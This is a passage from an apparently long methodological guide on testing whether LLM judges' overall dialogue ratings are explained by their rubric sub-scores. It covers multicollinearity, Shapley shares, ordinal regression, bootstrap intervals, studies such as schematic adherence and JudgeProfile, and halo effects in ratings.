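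Ratings of emotional understanding, relevance and consistency each predicted quality well on their own, while displays of knowledge predicted it poorly. But when annotators rated whole dialogues on a five-point scale, each dimension added relatively little predictive information to the others. Labels for specific behaviors in single turns, such as contradicting oneself or ignoring the user, overlapped less and predicted quality better overall.

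Residuals, the actual overall scores minus the predicted ones, deserve as much attention as the weights. A bend in a plot of residuals against predicted scores suggests that the relationship is not a straight line. Diagonal stripes in the plot are harmless and appear because there are only five possible overall scores. Researchers can also average the residuals for each chatbot, and a consistent gap from zero suggests that something outside the rubric affects the judge's scores. The ten or twenty dialogues with the largest residuals are also worth reading.

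### Why overlapping sub-scores have unstable weights

Now suppose that two sub-scores are nearly the same, as skill and talent probably are in the DSTC12 rubric. They correlate 0.95 with each other, and skill correlates 0.80 with the overall score while talent correlates 0.78. The same formulas give skill a weight of 0.61 and talent a weight of 0.21, so skill seems to matter three times as much. If talent's correlation with the overall score rises from 0.78 to 0.81, the weights become 0.31 and 0.51, and talent seems to matter more. R² only rises from 0.64 to 0.67, so the regression predicts the overall score about equally well both times, but its weights give almost no information about which sub-score matters more.

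The variance inflation factor, or VIF, measures this problem. Talent's regression weight depends only on the part of talent that skill can't predict. When both scores have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, skill predicts a share r² of talent's variance, and 1 − r² is left over. The sampling variance of a weight is roughly the error variance σ² divided by the number of dialogues n and by the variance of the predictor, here only the leftover part:

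variance of the weight ≈ σ² / (n × (1 − r²))

If skill and talent were uncorrelated, the variance would be σ²/n. The ratio of the two is the VIF:

VIF = 1 / (1 − r²)

For relevance and empathy, the VIF is 1/(1 − 0.36) = 1.6. For skill and talent, it is 1/(1 − 0.9025) = 10.3. The standard error grows with the square root of the VIF, so the standard errors of the skill and talent weights are about 3.2 times as large as they would be if the two scores were uncorrelated. With 120 dialogues, talent's weight of 0.21 has a standard error of about 0.18 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.55. With more than two sub-scores, the VIF formula uses the R² from predicting one sub-score from all the others instead of r².

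*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) reports an extreme case of overlapping sub-scores in university grading. Three LLM judges scored 3,041 student answers on coverage, reasoning and terminology, and a regression for each judge predicted the instructor's grade from these sub-scores. Qwen's coverage score had a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 44.6, which means the other two sub-scores predicted about 98% of its variation. DeepSeek's terminology score had a correlation of 0.65 with the instructor's grade, but its weight in the regression was −0.12.

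Zhao and colleagues attribute the negative weight on terminology to its overlap with coverage and reasoning, not to instructors punishing clear terminology. Those two sub-scores already account for most of what terminology shares with the grade, so the weight reflects only the small remainder. The weight is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the p-value is probably too small, because ordinary regression treats all 3,041 answers as independent when they come from 79 students and 50 questions. Coverage alone had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.80 with the grade, which gives an R² of 0.61 to 0.64, the same range as all three sub-scores together.

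*Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* relays advice to read correlations and regression weights together. A high correlation with a low weight suggests that a sub-score overlaps with others, while a low correlation with a high weight suggests suppression, meaning that the sub-score helps predict the aggregate mainly by canceling out irrelevant variation in another sub-score.

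### Splitting R² among sub-scores

Measures of relative importance divide R² among overlapping sub-scores. The usual method adds the sub-scores to the regression one at a time, records how much each raises R², and averages the gains over every possible order. In the example of relevance and empathy, relevance raises R² by 0.64 if added first and 0.30 if added second, for an average of 0.47. Empathy raises R² by 0.36 if added first and 0.02 if added second, for an average of 0.19. The two averages add up to the full R² of 0.66.

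These averages are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) traces their use in regression to a method published in 1980. Psychologists call them general dominance weights, which are part of dominance analysis. Azen (2000), in *Inference for Predictor Comparisons*, distinguishes several kinds of dominance. In the strictest kind, complete dominance, one sub-score adds more than another to the R² of every combination of the remaining ones. For nine sub-scores, dominance analysis needs the R² of all 2⁹ = 512 subsets, which a computer can calculate quickly.

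| Sub-scores | Correlation with each other | Correlations with overall | Weights | VIF | R² | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, empathy | 0.60 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.69, 0.19 | 1.6 | 0.66 | 0.47, 0.19 |
| Skill, talent | 0.95 | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.61, 0.21 | 10.3 | 0.64 | 0.34, 0.31 |
| Skill, talent after the small change | 0.95 | 0.80, 0.81 | 0.31, 0.51 | 10.3 | 0.67 | 0.32, 0.34 |

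Swapping the weights barely changes the shares for skill and talent, but it reverses their order, so a ranking by importance needs its own check. *Predicting self-rated mental and physical health* resampled its data 1,000 times to see how often two predictors kept the same order.

Shapley shares can understate the importance of sub-dimensions that duplicate each other. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) considers an outcome that depends on one predictor when the data contain d perfectly correlated copies of it. Each copy receives only 1/d of the credit. If skill, talent and capability always had the same score, each would get a third of what skill would get alone, and a developer might drop all three as unimportant. Combining near-duplicates before computing shares, so that the group gets a single share, is safer.

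These numbers describe how a particular set of scores varies together, not what would happen if a chatbot improved on one dimension. They can also depend on who produced the scores. *JudgeProfile* (2026) predicted the verdicts of 19 judges from 87 attributes of the answers. Harmfulness had an average weight of −5.71 when the predictors were each judge's own readings of the attributes, but −2.54 when they were a common set of readings based on the majority.

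### Squared terms, products and new dialogues

A straight-line formula assumes that one more point of relevance always has the same effect. Adding the square of relevance lets the effect grow or shrink along the scale. Adding the product of relevance and safety lets the effect of relevance depend on how safe the dialogue was. With every square and every product, the formula becomes:

overall = b₀ + Σ bⱼxⱼ + Σ bⱼⱼxⱼ² + Σ bⱼₗxⱼxₗ + error

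Researchers should subtract the average from each sub-score before squaring it. This makes the regression weights much easier to interpret without changing the predictions. If the scores 1 to 5 are equally common, a score and its square have a correlation of 0.98, but subtracting the average of 3 first reduces the correlation to zero.

The longer formula overfits easily. Least squares fits chance patterns in the data as well as real ones, so even predictors made of random numbers produce an R² above zero. With p such predictors and n dialogues, the average R² is about p/(n − 1). Nine random sub-scores and 120 dialogues would give 9/119, or about 0.08. Adding the nine squares and 36 products makes 54 predictors and raises the average to about 0.45.

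*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to measure schematic adherence, the R² from predicting a judge's overall verdict from its own sub-scores. The judges compared single answers on five criteria. Adding the squares of the five sub-scores and their ten pairwise products raised R² by 0.02 to 0.04. Adding terms can never lower R² on the data used for fitting, so a small gain is weak evidence that the extra terms matter unless it repeats on new data.

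For this test, the researcher fits the weights on one set of dialogues and predicts the overall scores of another. DSTC12 already has a suitable division. The 185 development conversations can supply the weights, averages and standard deviations, and the 120 test conversations can supply the held-out R²:

held-out R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A held-out R² can be negative, which means the formula predicts worse than guessing the average. When there are too few dialogues to set some aside, the researcher can use cross-validation instead. The researcher splits the dialogues into, for example, ten parts, fits the formula on nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been predicted. If the dialogues come from several chatbots, leaving out one whole chatbot at a time is a harder test, and a more relevant one if the developer plans to use the rubric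 on new models.

### When to use ordinal regression

Ordinary regression assumes equal steps between scores and can predict scores outside the scale. Ordinal regression uses only the order of the scores. Syiem and Velloso (2026) explain the usual version in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*. It assumes that cutpoints divide a hidden, continuous quality into the scores on the scale. A five-point scale has four cutpoints, and a dialogue scores a 3 when its hidden quality falls between the second and third.

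Suppose that among dialogues of average relevance, 10% get a 1, 15% a 2, 25% a 3, 30% a 4 and 20% a 5. If the hidden quality follows a standard normal curve, 10% of these dialogues fall below −1.28, so the first cutpoint is −1.28. The others are −0.67, 0 and 0.84. The regression estimates the cutpoints together with how far each sub-score shifts the curve. If one more standard deviation of relevance shifts it up by 0.5, the share of 5s rises from 20% to 37% and the share of 1s falls from 10% to about 4%.

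Statisticians have argued for decades about whether using ordinal models is worth the trouble. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, say that treating ordinal scores as ordinary numbers leads to errors that this approach has no sure way to detect. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that this treatment can reverse the direction of an effect, and that collecting more data doesn't help. By contrast, *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) predicted little difference between linear and ordinal models for its seven-point quality ratings, which had low skew and few scores at either end, and ran both to check.

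Ordinal regression is the better choice when the overall score takes only three or four values in practice, when many dialogues score at the top of the scale, or when the developer wants the probability of a low score. Linear regression is easier to explain and has a true R², while ordinal models have only approximate substitutes. If the two models disagree about which sub-scores matter, the linear weights call for caution. RDocumentation describes an R package that runs dominance analysis on both kinds of model.

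### Putting uncertainty on every figure

The bootstrap is a general way to estimate uncertainty. From a set of 120 dialogues, a program draws 120 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates every correlation, weight and R² on this sample, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results for each statistic forms its 95% interval.

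The program has to draw whole dialogues, with all their scores. If a judge scored each dialogue three times, or scored each of its 15 turns, the scores from one dialogue are not independent. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow. Conversations held by the same person are not independent either. In the study by Finch and colleagues, 46 students held the 400 conversations, so a careful analysis might resample students as well.

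Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, tested what to resample when several systems have summarized the same documents. They split the systems and documents into halves, calculated 95% intervals for the correlation from one half, and checked whether these contained the correlation in the other half. The intervals contained it 58–73% of the time when only documents were resampled, and 82–98% of the time when both systems and documents were. A developer who wants to know whether a rubric will work on a new chatbot should therefore resample chatbots as well as dialogues, which requires more than three or four chatbots.

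### Restricted range, small samples and pooled systems

A correlation depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose relevance has a correlation of 0.8 with the overall score, and the developer then looks only at the better chatbots, where relevance varies half as much. If the slope and the size of the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.55 and R² falls from 0.64 to 0.31, even though the judge has not changed. Choosing dialogues that cover the whole scale raises the correlation. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) found that very weak systems can also inflate agreement. Across 75 search systems, Kendall's correlation between human and LLM assessments was 0.89, but fell to 0.84 without the worst 15.

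Correlations estimated from small samples are imprecise. With 120 dialogues, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.86. Across the nine agents in ToolTurns, the correlation of 0.23 between composite score and task success has an interval of about −0.52 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one.

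Pooling scores from several chatbots can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose that within each of two chatbots, empathy and overall scores are unrelated and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. If one chatbot averages a full point higher on both scores, the pooled correlation is 0.5. Evaluators can detect this effect by also calculating correlations within each chatbot, or remove it by subtracting each chatbot's average scores before fitting the regression.

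Correlating the average scores of each chatbot measures something different from correlating the scores of single dialogues, and usually gives higher figures. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, three judges ranked 32 models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.95 between each pair of judges. For single essays, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.81. Averaging over 81 essays cancels out much of the variation that makes single scores disagree. A developer who uses sub-scores to find faults in single dialogues needs the correlation across dialogues.

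### What to report

Another team can repeat the check if the report includes the following:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Judge model and version, full prompt, temperature, and whether scores came from one call or several | All of these can change the scores |
| Source of the overall score | A formula, the same judge and a human rater call for different readings |
| Number of dialogues, chatbots and raters, and how the researchers chose the dialogues | The range of quality affects every correlation |
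| Missing or unreadable scores and what happened to them | Dropping them can change the sample |
| Average, standard deviation and share of ties for each score | These reveal constant scores and crowding at one end |
| Type of correlation, and the full table of correlations, pooled and within chatbots | Readers can see overlap between sub-scores |
| Weights, VIFs, and R² on both fitted and held-out dialogues | The gap between the two R² values shows overfitting |
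| Intervals, and whether the bootstrap drew dialogues, chatbots or both | The intervals have different meanings |

Averages belong in the report because correlations don't show whether one set of scores is higher overall than another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges on the same 977 exam essays and found that their average scores ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 points above it, on a 1,000-point scale.

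Another team can recalculate the standardized weights, VIFs, fitted R² and Shapley shares from the table of correlations alone. To make a plot or run a held-out test, an ordinal regression or a bootstrap, the team needs the scores themselves, with the dialogue and chatbot labeled on every row.

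## How much of the overall score do the sub-scores explain?

Researchers have predicted LLM judges' overall verdicts from the judges' own sub-scores, with R² values from below 0.1 to above 0.9. Studies of human ratings, dating back to the 1990s, give some idea of what to expect.

### Predicting people's overall ratings

The best-known early method is *PARADISE* (Walker and colleagues, 1997), a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems such as automated telephone services. Users carry out tasks with a system and then report how satisfied they were. Linear regression predicts their satisfaction from task success and from the costs of the dialogue, such as its length or the number of repetitions:

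performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) is task success corrected for chance, each cᵢ is a cost, and N standardizes each measure. The weights α and wᵢ come from the regression. Most of these measures are objective, so a user's general impression of the system can't inflate them the way an LLM judge's general impression can inflate its sub-scores.

The important predictors differed between analyses. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes an analysis in which only task success and the number of repetitions were significant. For TOOT, a system that gave train timetables, *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999) found that speech recognition contributed most to satisfaction, followed by task success and elapsed time.

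Researchers also tested whether a formula fitted to one group of dialogues worked on another. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, predictions were much better when the new system was TOOT than when it was one called ANNIE. A formula fitted to novices' ratings failed to predict those of experienced ANNIE users. A good fit on one chatbot's conversations is therefore likely to weaken on another chatbot or another group of users.

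In 2020, Shikib Mehri and Maxine Eskenazi released two datasets, USR and FED, in which people rated chatbots on specific qualities and overall. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation* (Huynh, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) describes both. USR contains single replies from conversations about factual topics or between invented personas, each rated on five qualities and overall. FED contains 124 open-ended dialogues. People rated three replies from each dialogue on eight qualities, such as relevance and fluency, and the whole dialogue on ten, such as coherence and topic depth. They also gave each of these replies and dialogues an overall rating.

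Huynh and colleagues had language models rate the FED conversations. The largest, TNLGv2, has 530 billion parameters. When its prompt included three rated examples similar to the reply being rated, its overall scores for single replies had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with people's. Its best sub-scores, for how interesting and how engaging a reply was, reached only 0.38, and understandability reached 0.06. This model is old, but its results show that a judge's overall score can be better than its sub-scores. A low R² may then come from poor sub-scores, and forcing the overall score to follow them would make it worse.

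The closest human equivalent of a rubric check is the study of 400 student conversations by Finch and colleagues, which introduced a method called ABC-Eval. They collected four kinds of ratings for the same conversations and used each kind to predict the students' own ratings of quality:

| Method | What the annotators did | Predictors | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue ratings | Rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on each dimension | 7 | 2.8 |
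| Comparisons | Chose the better of two conversations on each dimension | 7 | 4.4 |
| Turn ratings | Rated every chatbot reply from 1 to 5 on each dimension | 7 | 19.9 |
| Behavior labels (ABC-Eval) | Marked whether each reply showed a specific behavior, such as contradicting common knowledge | 16 | 25.6 |

The comparisons did especially poorly. The behavior labels predicted quality best, and having more predictors should have given them only a small advantage. With 400 conversations, sixteen random predictors would give an average R² of about 0.04, and seven about 0.02. Finch and colleagues also chose which predictors to keep using adjusted R², which penalizes extra predictors.

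Finch and colleagues conclude that ratings of whole dialogues are a poor way to measure separate dimensions and should only be used for general quality. This is a concern for rubrics like the one in DSTC12, which asks for whole-dialogue ratings of separate dimensions. But the study covered only four chatbots, and Finch and colleagues caution that some results may not hold for others.

Behavior labels took the annotators about nine times as long as dialogue ratings, so they are an obvious job for an LLM. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) had the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT assign nine of the labels. On 1,634 replies, it did worse than people but often better than specialized classifiers. It often skipped replies when asked to label a whole dialogue at once, so the researchers gave it one reply and one behavior at a time.

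### Schematic adherence

Feuer and colleagues use schematic adherence to test whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own sub-scores. This measure is the larger of two R² values, one from a linear formula and one from the polynomial formula described earlier, which adds squares and products.

Feuer and colleagues applied it to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots. Each exchange is one question and one answer, so the results may not carry over to dialogues. The judge compares two answers to each question, one of them from a fixed baseline model such as GPT-4. In a single response, it gives a verdict and a short justification on each of five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style), then considers how much each criterion should count for that question and gives an overall verdict. Each of the six verdicts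 has five levels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which a program converts to scores from 1 to 5.

Four models acted as judges. Feuer and colleagues tested the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B with and without the long reasoning they can do before answering. The ranges in the table cover two sets of chatbots.

| Judge | Linear R² | R² with squares and products | Unexplained |
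|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87–90% |

The DeepSeek result is surprising because the judge could have reached a high R² by averaging the five sub-scores it had just written. Reasoning more than doubled R² for DeepSeek, although Feuer and colleagues describe the gains from reasoning as modest.

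A software bug could produce the same result. Suppose a program swaps the two answers in half of the comparisons to cancel out any preference for the first answer, then switches the overall verdicts back for those comparisons but not the sub-scores. R² would fall to about zero even if the judge were perfectly consistent. Reading twenty responses next to their recorded scores would reveal this kind of error.

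### Testing the measure

Schematic adherence is the larger of the two R² values, which is always the polynomial one because extra terms never lower R² on the data used for fitting. With five criteria, the polynomial formula has 20 predictors, 15 of them extra terms. The choice between the two values would matter only on new data, where the longer formula can do worse.

Whether the small gain from the extra terms is more than chance depends on how many of the judgments were independent. With 500 questions and ten or eleven chatbots, each judge made more than 5,000 comparisons. If these were all independent, 15 random extra predictors would add at most 0.003. But answers to the same question have much in common, and if each question counted as only one observation, the 15 predictors could add as much as 0.03. Even then, the gain for GPT-4o-mini is probably real, because its linear formula leaves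 little variation for random predictors to explain. The gain of about 0.03 for DeepSeek without reasoning could be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the prompt tells the judge to weight the criteria differently for each question, while the regression uses the same weights for all questions. Suppose half the questions are coding tasks and half are story-writing tasks. The judge bases its verdict entirely on correctness for code and entirely on style for stories, which is a reasonable reading of its instructions. If correctness and style scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best formula gives each a weight of 0.5, and R² is only 0.5. Adding squares and products of the scores doesn't improve the fit, because they contain no information about the type of question. Separate regressions for code and stories would each have an R² of 1.

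The size of this effect depends on how strongly the sub-scores correlate. In the same example, R² is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between correctness and style. With a correlation of 0.9, R² would be 0.95, because switching between two nearly identical scores barely changes the overall score. Feuer and colleagues found that most of their criteria were nearly interchangeable. If that holds for single judgments as well as average scores, changing weights can explain only a small part of the unexplained variation.

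The R² values in the table come from a single regression formula for all questions. The paper's appendix also defines a version with separate weights for each cluster of similar questions, and a measure of how stable those weights are. A developer with both technical support and casual dialogues should fit a separate regression to each before concluding that the judge ignores its rubric.

### Stable weights that differ between judges

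The weights also show whether a judge has consistent priorities, which R² doesn't. *JudgeProfile*, published in September 2026, examines this with 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Twenty-one judges gave an overall preference for each pair and compared the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy. The judges compared one attribute per call and repeated each comparison with the answers in the opposite order, which took 182.7 million calls. A comparison counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

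The researchers then fitted a logistic regression for each judge:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + Σ wₖdₖ)

Here dₖ is +1 if A has more of attribute k, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent answer. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. The main analysis left out two very small models because they chose the second answer about 80% of the time.

To test whether the weights were stable, the researchers fitted them on two halves of the data and correlated the results, which gave 0.84 to 0.97 for the 19 remaining judges. Half the data gives less precise weights than all of it, so they applied the standard Spearman–Brown correction:

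reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

The least stable judge had r = 0.837, which gives a reliability of 1.674/1.837 = 0.91. The most stable judge reached 0.99. The weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. A simulation in which all judges had the same priorities gave 0.94, so imprecise estimates can't account for most of the disagreement between judges' weights.

For one question, a request for a home workout, all 19 judges found answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent response on insight found answer A more insightful. Yet eight judges preferred A overall and eleven preferred B. Across the whole dataset, pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 86% of the attributes that both compared consistently. Agreement falls to about 70% when each attribute comparison is used without a repeat to filter out inconsistent answers.

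The judges might have different weights because they perceive the attributes differently. To test this, the researchers replaced each judge's own attribute comparisons with the majority view of all the judges and fitted the weights again. The average correlation between judges was then 0.58, so sharing the same inputs did not bring their priorities closer. The formulas still predicted the judges' verdicts correctly about 82% of the time.

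*JudgeProfile* reports accuracy rather than R², but one can be roughly converted to the other. If the judge and the formula each prefer A as often as B, the correlation between predicted and actual verdicts is twice the accuracy minus 1, and R² is the square of that correlation. An accuracy of 0.82 gives a correlation of 0.64 and an R² of 0.41. Accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 across judges, equivalent to R² values from about 0.19 to 0.55. These are similar to most of the values Feuer and colleagues found, although *JudgeProfile* used many more attributes and asked about each one separately.

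A moderate R² is therefore compatible with stable weights, but estimating them takes a lot of data. Fitting the weights on one dataset at a time reduced agreement between the two halves to between 0.19 and 0.78, with the lowest value coming from a dataset of only 807 pairs. A rubric with nine sub-scores needs far fewer weights than 87, but a developer with 120 dialogues should still repeat the regression on random halves before concluding that a judge gives more weight to empathy than to relevance.

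The right weights also depend on whose preferences the judge is supposed to match. The reference labels favored the longer answer 79% of the time in one dataset but only 27% of the time in another. Fitting separate weights to each dataset's labels, while keeping the judges' attribute comparisons unchanged, raised average agreement with the labels on new pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%, with gains for all 21 judges. A judge may therefore agree poorly with people because of how it weights its sub-scores, even when the sub-scores are usable.

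Writing criteria into a prompt is a less direct way of changing priorities. The researchers gave four judges a rubric of the six attributes with the largest weights. Agreement with the labels improved, but the judges' original attribute comparisons predicted their new verdicts less well. For Qwen3.5-4B, the accuracy of these predictions fell from 77% to 74%. Changing the prompt can therefore improve the verdicts while making the sub-scores fit them less well, at least if the sub-scores still come from the old prompt.

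### Why R² ranges from below 0.1 to above 0.9

Feuer and colleagues report a linear R² as low as 0.07, while Bhat and Varma report values from 0.755 to 0.934. Such gaps probably depend partly on whether the judge scores each text alone or compares two.

Suppose the true quality of answers has a variance of 1, with 0.7 due to the question (some questions are hard for every chatbot) and 0.3 due to the chatbot. The judge's sub-score and overall score each equal this quality plus a separate random error with a variance of 0.25. When the judge scores single answers, the correlation between the two scores is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and R² is 0.64. When it compares two answers to the same question, the effect of the question cancels out. The difference in quality has a variance of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and each error has a variance of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The correlation falls to 0.6/1.1 = 0.55, and R² to 0.30. The judge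 is as consistent as before, but the comparison has removed most of the variation that both scores shared.

The choice of judge also makes a large difference. The sub-scores left 26% of the variation in the overall score unexplained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 90% with DeepSeek without reasoning. Both judged the same chatbot answers, so differences in the material can't explain the gap. The judges may have used the scale differently, though. The prompt includes an instruction to choose a tie when in doubt, and a judge that often does so has little variation in its overall verdicts.

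Coarse scales also reduce R². Even a judge that calculates its overall verdict exactly from the sub-scores will have an R² below 1 if it then rounds the verdict to the nearest whole number. If the unrounded verdicts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, R² is about 0.92. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 0.75. Rounding alone could therefore produce as much unexplained variation as Feuer and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini, but only if the model's verdicts were close together.

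The wording of the rubric and the number of calls can also change the scores. In a separate test, Feuer and colleagues asked the judge about correctness, conciseness or style separately. The chatbots' scores changed a lot, but their ranking stayed mostly the same. R² can still change when the ranking doesn't, because the regression depends on individual verdicts.

Responses that a program can't read are another source of trouble, because Feuer and colleagues record a missing score as a tie. Suppose the overall verdict and a sub-score are always identical, so that R² is 1, and then a share p of the overall verdicts become ties by default. The new value is:

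R² = (1 − p)V / (V + pd²)

Here V is the variance of the original scores and d is the distance between their average and a tie. With 17% failures and an average at a tie, R² falls to 0.83. If the baseline model usually wins, and the average is 1.5 points from a tie with a standard deviation of 0.7, R² falls to 0.47. If the sub-score and the verdict fail in the same responses, R² remains 1 because both become ties.

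Without reasoning, 13% and 17% of DeepSeek's sub-scores were unreadable, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini. This may explain part of the difference between them. Unreadable scores can't explain much of QwQ's result, because about 60% of the variation was unexplained on both sets of chatbots, while the failure rate was only 0.8% on one and 5.2% on the other. GPT-3.5-Turbo's missing sub-scores were mostly for safety, where 33% were missing. A regression would tend to underestimate the importance of safety to that judge, because the missing scores become artificial ties.

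The range of quality among the chatbots can affect R², as it can any correlation. The first set in Arena-Hard Auto ran from OPT-125m, a tiny model that can barely hold a conversation, to versions of GPT-4. The second set had newer and generally more capable models. R² was nearly the same for both sets, so the range of quality probably had little effect here. It could matter much more when a company tests two similar versions of one chatbot.

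Averaging many verdicts before fitting the regression raises R², just as it raises correlations. Arena-Hard Auto's ratings for whole chatbots have a linear R² of 0.998, even though single verdicts from the same benchmark fit much less closely.

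## Do the sub-scores measure different things or repeat one impression?

Suppose a judge's scores for empathy and relevance have a correlation of 0.65. One explanation is that the two qualities actually tend to occur together, because a chatbot that follows the conversation closely can respond well to both its content and the user's feelings. The other is the halo effect, in which a general impression or one striking feature makes all of the judge's sub-scores more similar.

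The correlation alone can't separate these explanations. Suppose true empathy and true relevance each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and the judge's general impression adds the same random amount, with a variance of h, to both scores. The correlation between the scores is then:

r = (ρ + h) / (1 + h)

A true correlation of 0.65 with no halo gives r = 0.65, and so does a true correlation of 0.3 with h = 1, since 1.3/2 = 0.65. If the overlap is real, a low empathy score is evidence of poor empathy, but if it comes from halo, a warm chatbot can score low on empathy because its answers were off topic. A developer reading that score may then fix the wrong thing.

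### Thorndike, Cooper and the halo–accuracy paradox

The psychologist Edward Thorndike coined the term "halo effect" in 1920, after noticing that ratings of people's separate traits were very highly and very evenly correlated. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.64 with ratings of character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. The figure for physique is the most suspicious, since there is little reason to expect more intelligent cadets to be so much fitter. Thorndike's explanation was that raters tended "to think of the person in general as rather good or rather inferior" (quoted in Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014, *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*).

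Cooper (1981) defined halo more cautiously, as "putatively inflated correlations" (quoted in Kim, 2020, *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*). The word "putatively" matters because researchers can call a correlation inflated only if they know what it should have been, and they rarely do.

Cooper also described a "halo-accuracy paradox", in which raters with more halo are not reliably less accurate. Kim cites a 1989 meta-analysis by Murphy and Balzer that found only a weak relationship between halo and accuracy. If good essays tend to be good in most respects, a general impression is a decent guess at each separate quality. Halo can even help when the only purpose is to rank people by overall performance, because it makes the scores more consistent. A company choosing between two chatbots might therefore tolerate a level of halo that would make the scores useless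 for diagnosing either one's particular strengths and weaknesses.

### Three explanations of halo

Kim describes three causal models that Fisicaro and Lance proposed in 1990. In the general impression model, the rater's view of the whole performance affects every rating. An LLM judge might give a fluent, confident chatbot a high empathy score even though it ignored the user's distress. In the salient dimension model, one noticeable quality affects the ratings of the others, so a chatbot that repeats itself five times also loses points for relevance. The inadequate discrimination model applies when raters can't tell the dimensions apart, perhaps because the rubric is unclear. This is likely with the DSTC12 definitions of skill and talent, which are nearly identical.

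Correlations do little to show whether sub-scores overlap because of a general impression or because of one salient dimension. If a general impression accounts for all the overlap, two sub-scores have a correlation of λᵢλⱼ, where λᵢ is the correlation between sub-score i and that impression. If a salient dimension s accounts for all of it, their correlation is rᵢₛrⱼₛ, where rᵢₛ is the correlation between sub-score i and s. Both formulas have the same form, so to tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to vary something and see how the scores change.

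Kim had eleven newly trained raters score 30 essays by second-language writers on content, organization, vocabulary and language use, and varied the order of these criteria. Halo across the group was about equally strong in the usual and reverse orders, but weaker when the order was random. Thirty essays is a small sample, but random ordering is easy to try on an LLM judge, since most prompts list the dimensions in a fixed order.

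### Halo that comes from the rubric

Humphry and Heldsinger argue that the layout of a rubric can produce what looks like a halo effect. They studied a writing test in Western Australia, in which about 200 raters scored stories by roughly 87,000 students a year on nine criteria. Most of the criteria had eight levels, from 0 to 7. About 55% of students received the same score on at least seven of the nine. Their totals bunched around 9, 18 and 27, the sums of nine 1s, nine 2s and nine 3s. Scores for reading and mathematics had no such clusters.

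The researchers first suspected that the halo pattern came from the overall judgment raters made before scoring the criteria. They had 27 raters score 632 stories, with each rater scoring only one criterion, so that nine different people scored each story. The pattern remained. They then looked for overlap in the wording of the criteria. For example, a story earned a 2 on one criterion for having a beginning and a complication, and a 2 on another for having two or more connected ideas, so almost any story that met one description met the other. Rewriting these descriptions reduced the pattern only modestly in a trial with 300 stories.

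Finally, a team abandoned the grid. They compared about 100 sample stories and wrote as many levels for each criterion as they could distinguish, which was three for paragraphing and seven for vocabulary. The clusters had appeared five years in a row, but they disappeared after the change and did not return in the following three years. The test's reliability fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.94. Because the halo effect inflates reliability, this drop doesn't mean the old rubric was better.

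This evidence is only suggestive. The new rubric also had some different criteria, so the grid was not the only change. Smooth totals don't prove that raters judged each criterion separately, because a single general impression would also produce them if the cutoffs between scores differed across criteria. The experiment with one criterion per rater doesn't fully rule out general impressions either, because nine people who independently liked a story might each have given it a high score on their one criterion.

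Still, most dialogue rubrics have the layout that Humphry and Heldsinger criticize. DSTC12 and ToolTurns both use five levels for every dimension, but a judge probably can't distinguish exactly as many levels of empathy as of non-repetition.

### Why a high alpha can be bad news

Cronbach's alpha is the usual statistic for whether a set of scores belongs together. For k standardized sub-scores with an average correlation of r̄, it is:

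α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

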